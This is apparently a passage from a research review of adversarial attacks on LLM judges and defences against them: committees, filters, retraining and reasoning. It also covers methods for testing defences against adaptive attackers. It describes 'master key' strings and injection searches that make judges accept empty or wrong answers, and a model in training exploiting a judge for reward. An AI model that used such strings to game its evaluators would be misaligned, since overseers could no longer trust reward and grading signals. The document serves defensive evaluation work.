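The thesis describes the larger committees as reducing attack success by 47 to 55 percentage points relative to Gemma-3-4B, the weakest single judge, against which 73.8% of attacks succeed. An operator could instead use Claude 3 Opus alone, against which 42.9% succeed. Compared with Opus, a committee of three lowers attack success by only 3.5 points, well within the margin of error. A committee of seven lowers it by 23.6 points but needs seven times as many calls.

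The size of the reduction is also hard to explain. If the attack fooled each of the five models independently, at that model's own attack success rate, it would fool at least three of them 66% of the time, not 26.8%. Voting normally helps only when most members are usually right, but the attack fooled three of these five judges more than half the time. The thesis notes this and attributes the gain to differences between the models.

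Two things could explain it. The study counts a large change in either direction as a success, so one member's inflated score and another's lowered score can cancel out in the median. The search may also have targeted a single member, producing text that worked less well on the rest. In that case, an attacker who could see the committee's final verdict might do much better. Running the search against that verdict would settle the question.

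The thesis also compares committees with three filters: a perplexity check, a list of forbidden phrases and a trained classifier. It reports attack success of 42.1% with all three filters combined, far worse than with committees, but in the original paper that figure is the share of attack texts the filters failed to detect. An undetected text doesn't always fool the judge. If undetected texts succeeded at the search's average rate of 58.6%, attack success with the combined filters would be about 25%, close to the result for five judges.

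Combining the filters also helped less than their separate results suggest. The search's texts got past the individual filters 58.4%, 63.7% and 67.5% of the time. If the filters made independent mistakes, 25% of the texts would get past all three, but 42.1% did, so the filters often missed the same texts. The filters may also block honest work, since the list of suspicious phrases includes "test case" and "special case", which are common in discussions of code.

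Judges can miss the same things too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured agreement among four safety judges with a score based on entropy. With *p* as the share of judges that call a reply harmful,

agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A unanimous vote scores 1 for agreement, a three-to-one vote scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. Judges that agreed strongly with each other did not always match the human labels, and averaging their scores did not produce a clear match with human ratings either.

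The two studies are compatible, because a majority vote corrects a mistake only when most members don't make it. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of answers and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on 10.4%. If they are all wrong on the same answers, the majority is still wrong on 20%, and their agreement makes the verdict look more reliable than it is. A committee therefore needs testing on answers that people have labelled, including honest ones.

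Repeated votes by one model are even less dependable. Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B reason step by step five times and took the majority verdict. Its acceptance rate, averaged over ten empty replies, rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. For Qwen2.5-72B, the same change lowered the rate from 66.8% to 50.9%. Because they added reasoning and voting together, we can't separate the two effects.

### Retraining the judge

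Zhao and colleagues also retrained judges to reject such replies, which they call "master keys". They took 160,000 graded answers from an existing dataset and added 20,000 new examples. To make each one, they had GPT-4o-mini write a solution, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it incorrect. That sentence usually introduces a solution without giving one. They kept the ten test replies out of the training data. The table shows how often three versions of Qwen2.5-7B accepted those replies across five datasets.

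| Judge | Average | Most effective reply on any dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on the 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Also trained on the 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the average improvement came from ordinary training in grading, but the extra examples clearly improved the worst case. They barely harmed honest grading. On 500 answers, the final judge's agreement with people was 0.90 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, compared with 0.91 without the extra examples. On a difficult public benchmark, its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 82.5%. The retrained judge also needs no additional calls.

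In a later test, Li, Wu and Liu confirmed that the original ten replies almost never fooled this judge. But on 2.25% to 9.63% of questions, depending on the dataset, at least one string from their own, much larger collection did. Part of that increase comes from trying more strings. When they added the strings to a wrong solution instead of replacing it, none worked.

The retraining therefore generalised well, though not completely. But these strings came from searches on other models, so an attacker who targets this judge may achieve a rate above even 9.63%. Another specialised judge, General-Verifier, accepted at most 3.77% of wrong answers with strings from other models, but a text that imitated its template raised the rate to 32% on one dataset.

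Li, Wu and Liu then retrained judges on 10,000 examples each. For Omni-Judge, they varied the attack strings in the training data and tested the retrained versions on strings found with other model families.

| Attack strings used in training | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.42% | At least 98.5% |
| 5, each of a different type | 1.25% | 83.5% |
| 10, covering nine types | 3.99% | 100% |
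| 50, mostly of two types | 99.92% | 100% |
| 265, without balancing the types | 32.25% | 100% |
| 265, with equal exposure to nine types | 10.00% | 100% |

If the test had included only attacks, the version trained on five strings would have looked best, even though it rejects about one correct answer in six. The unbalanced training cut the success rate of strings from the judge's own model family from 99% to zero but left the judge no better against unfamiliar strings. A test that used only the familiar strings would not have shown this. The versions trained on 5 to 50 strings each come from a single training run, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

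### Attacking the defended judge again

A defence may block an old attack in a way that an attacker who knows the defence can easily get around. For example, re-tokenisation can break an attack string that depends on particular tokens, but the attacker can apply the same splitting while searching for strings and keep only those that still work.

In Maloyan and Namiot's results, a plain instruction got past all three filters 18.5% of the time, the best fixed attack 35.6% and the search-based attack 42.1%. An attacker who searched against the filters themselves could probably do better.

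| Defence | Did anyone revise the attack against it? |
|---|---|
| RobustJudge's eight defences | No. Li, Xu and colleagues leave attackers who know the defence to future work |
| Tool results and warnings | Yes. Gros and Gleave ran new searches against every layout |
| Filters | Partly. The search by Maloyan and Namiot used an estimate of detection |
| Committees | Unclear. The results don't identify the judge that guided the search |
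| Judge retrained by Zhao and colleagues | No. The later strings came from searches on other models |
| Judges retrained by Li, Wu and Liu | Yes, with new searches on the retrained judges |

Even a new search for attacks can be too weak to show whether a defence helps. Li, Wu and Liu's search failed in all 50 attempts against the retrained Omni-Judge, but the same kind of search had found few genuine attacks on that judge before retraining. A separate test with 3,954 new strings from two other models is more informative. Those strings fooled the version with balanced training on 12.25% of questions and the version with unbalanced training on 31%.

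The training runs tested the defence harder because the model in training could keep adapting to the retrained judge. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, retraining reduced the average number of wrongly rewarded answers from 655 to 42 out of 8,000. The model in training had only half a billion parameters, and a more capable one might find other exploits.

On the mathematics task, Gros and Gleave searched for attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with its reasoning off, then replayed them with reasoning on. When the answer was in a tool result, attack success fell from 97% to 27%. Reasoning may be a good defence here, but the attacks were not found with reasoning on. A new search against the reasoning model would show how much of the improvement lasts.

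For a fair comparison, a tester can run the same search, with the same number of attempts, on the judge with and without the defence. The attacker should know how the defence works and receive the final decision after the defence has been applied. The tester should report the attacker's success after different numbers of attempts, because a defence may only slow the search down.
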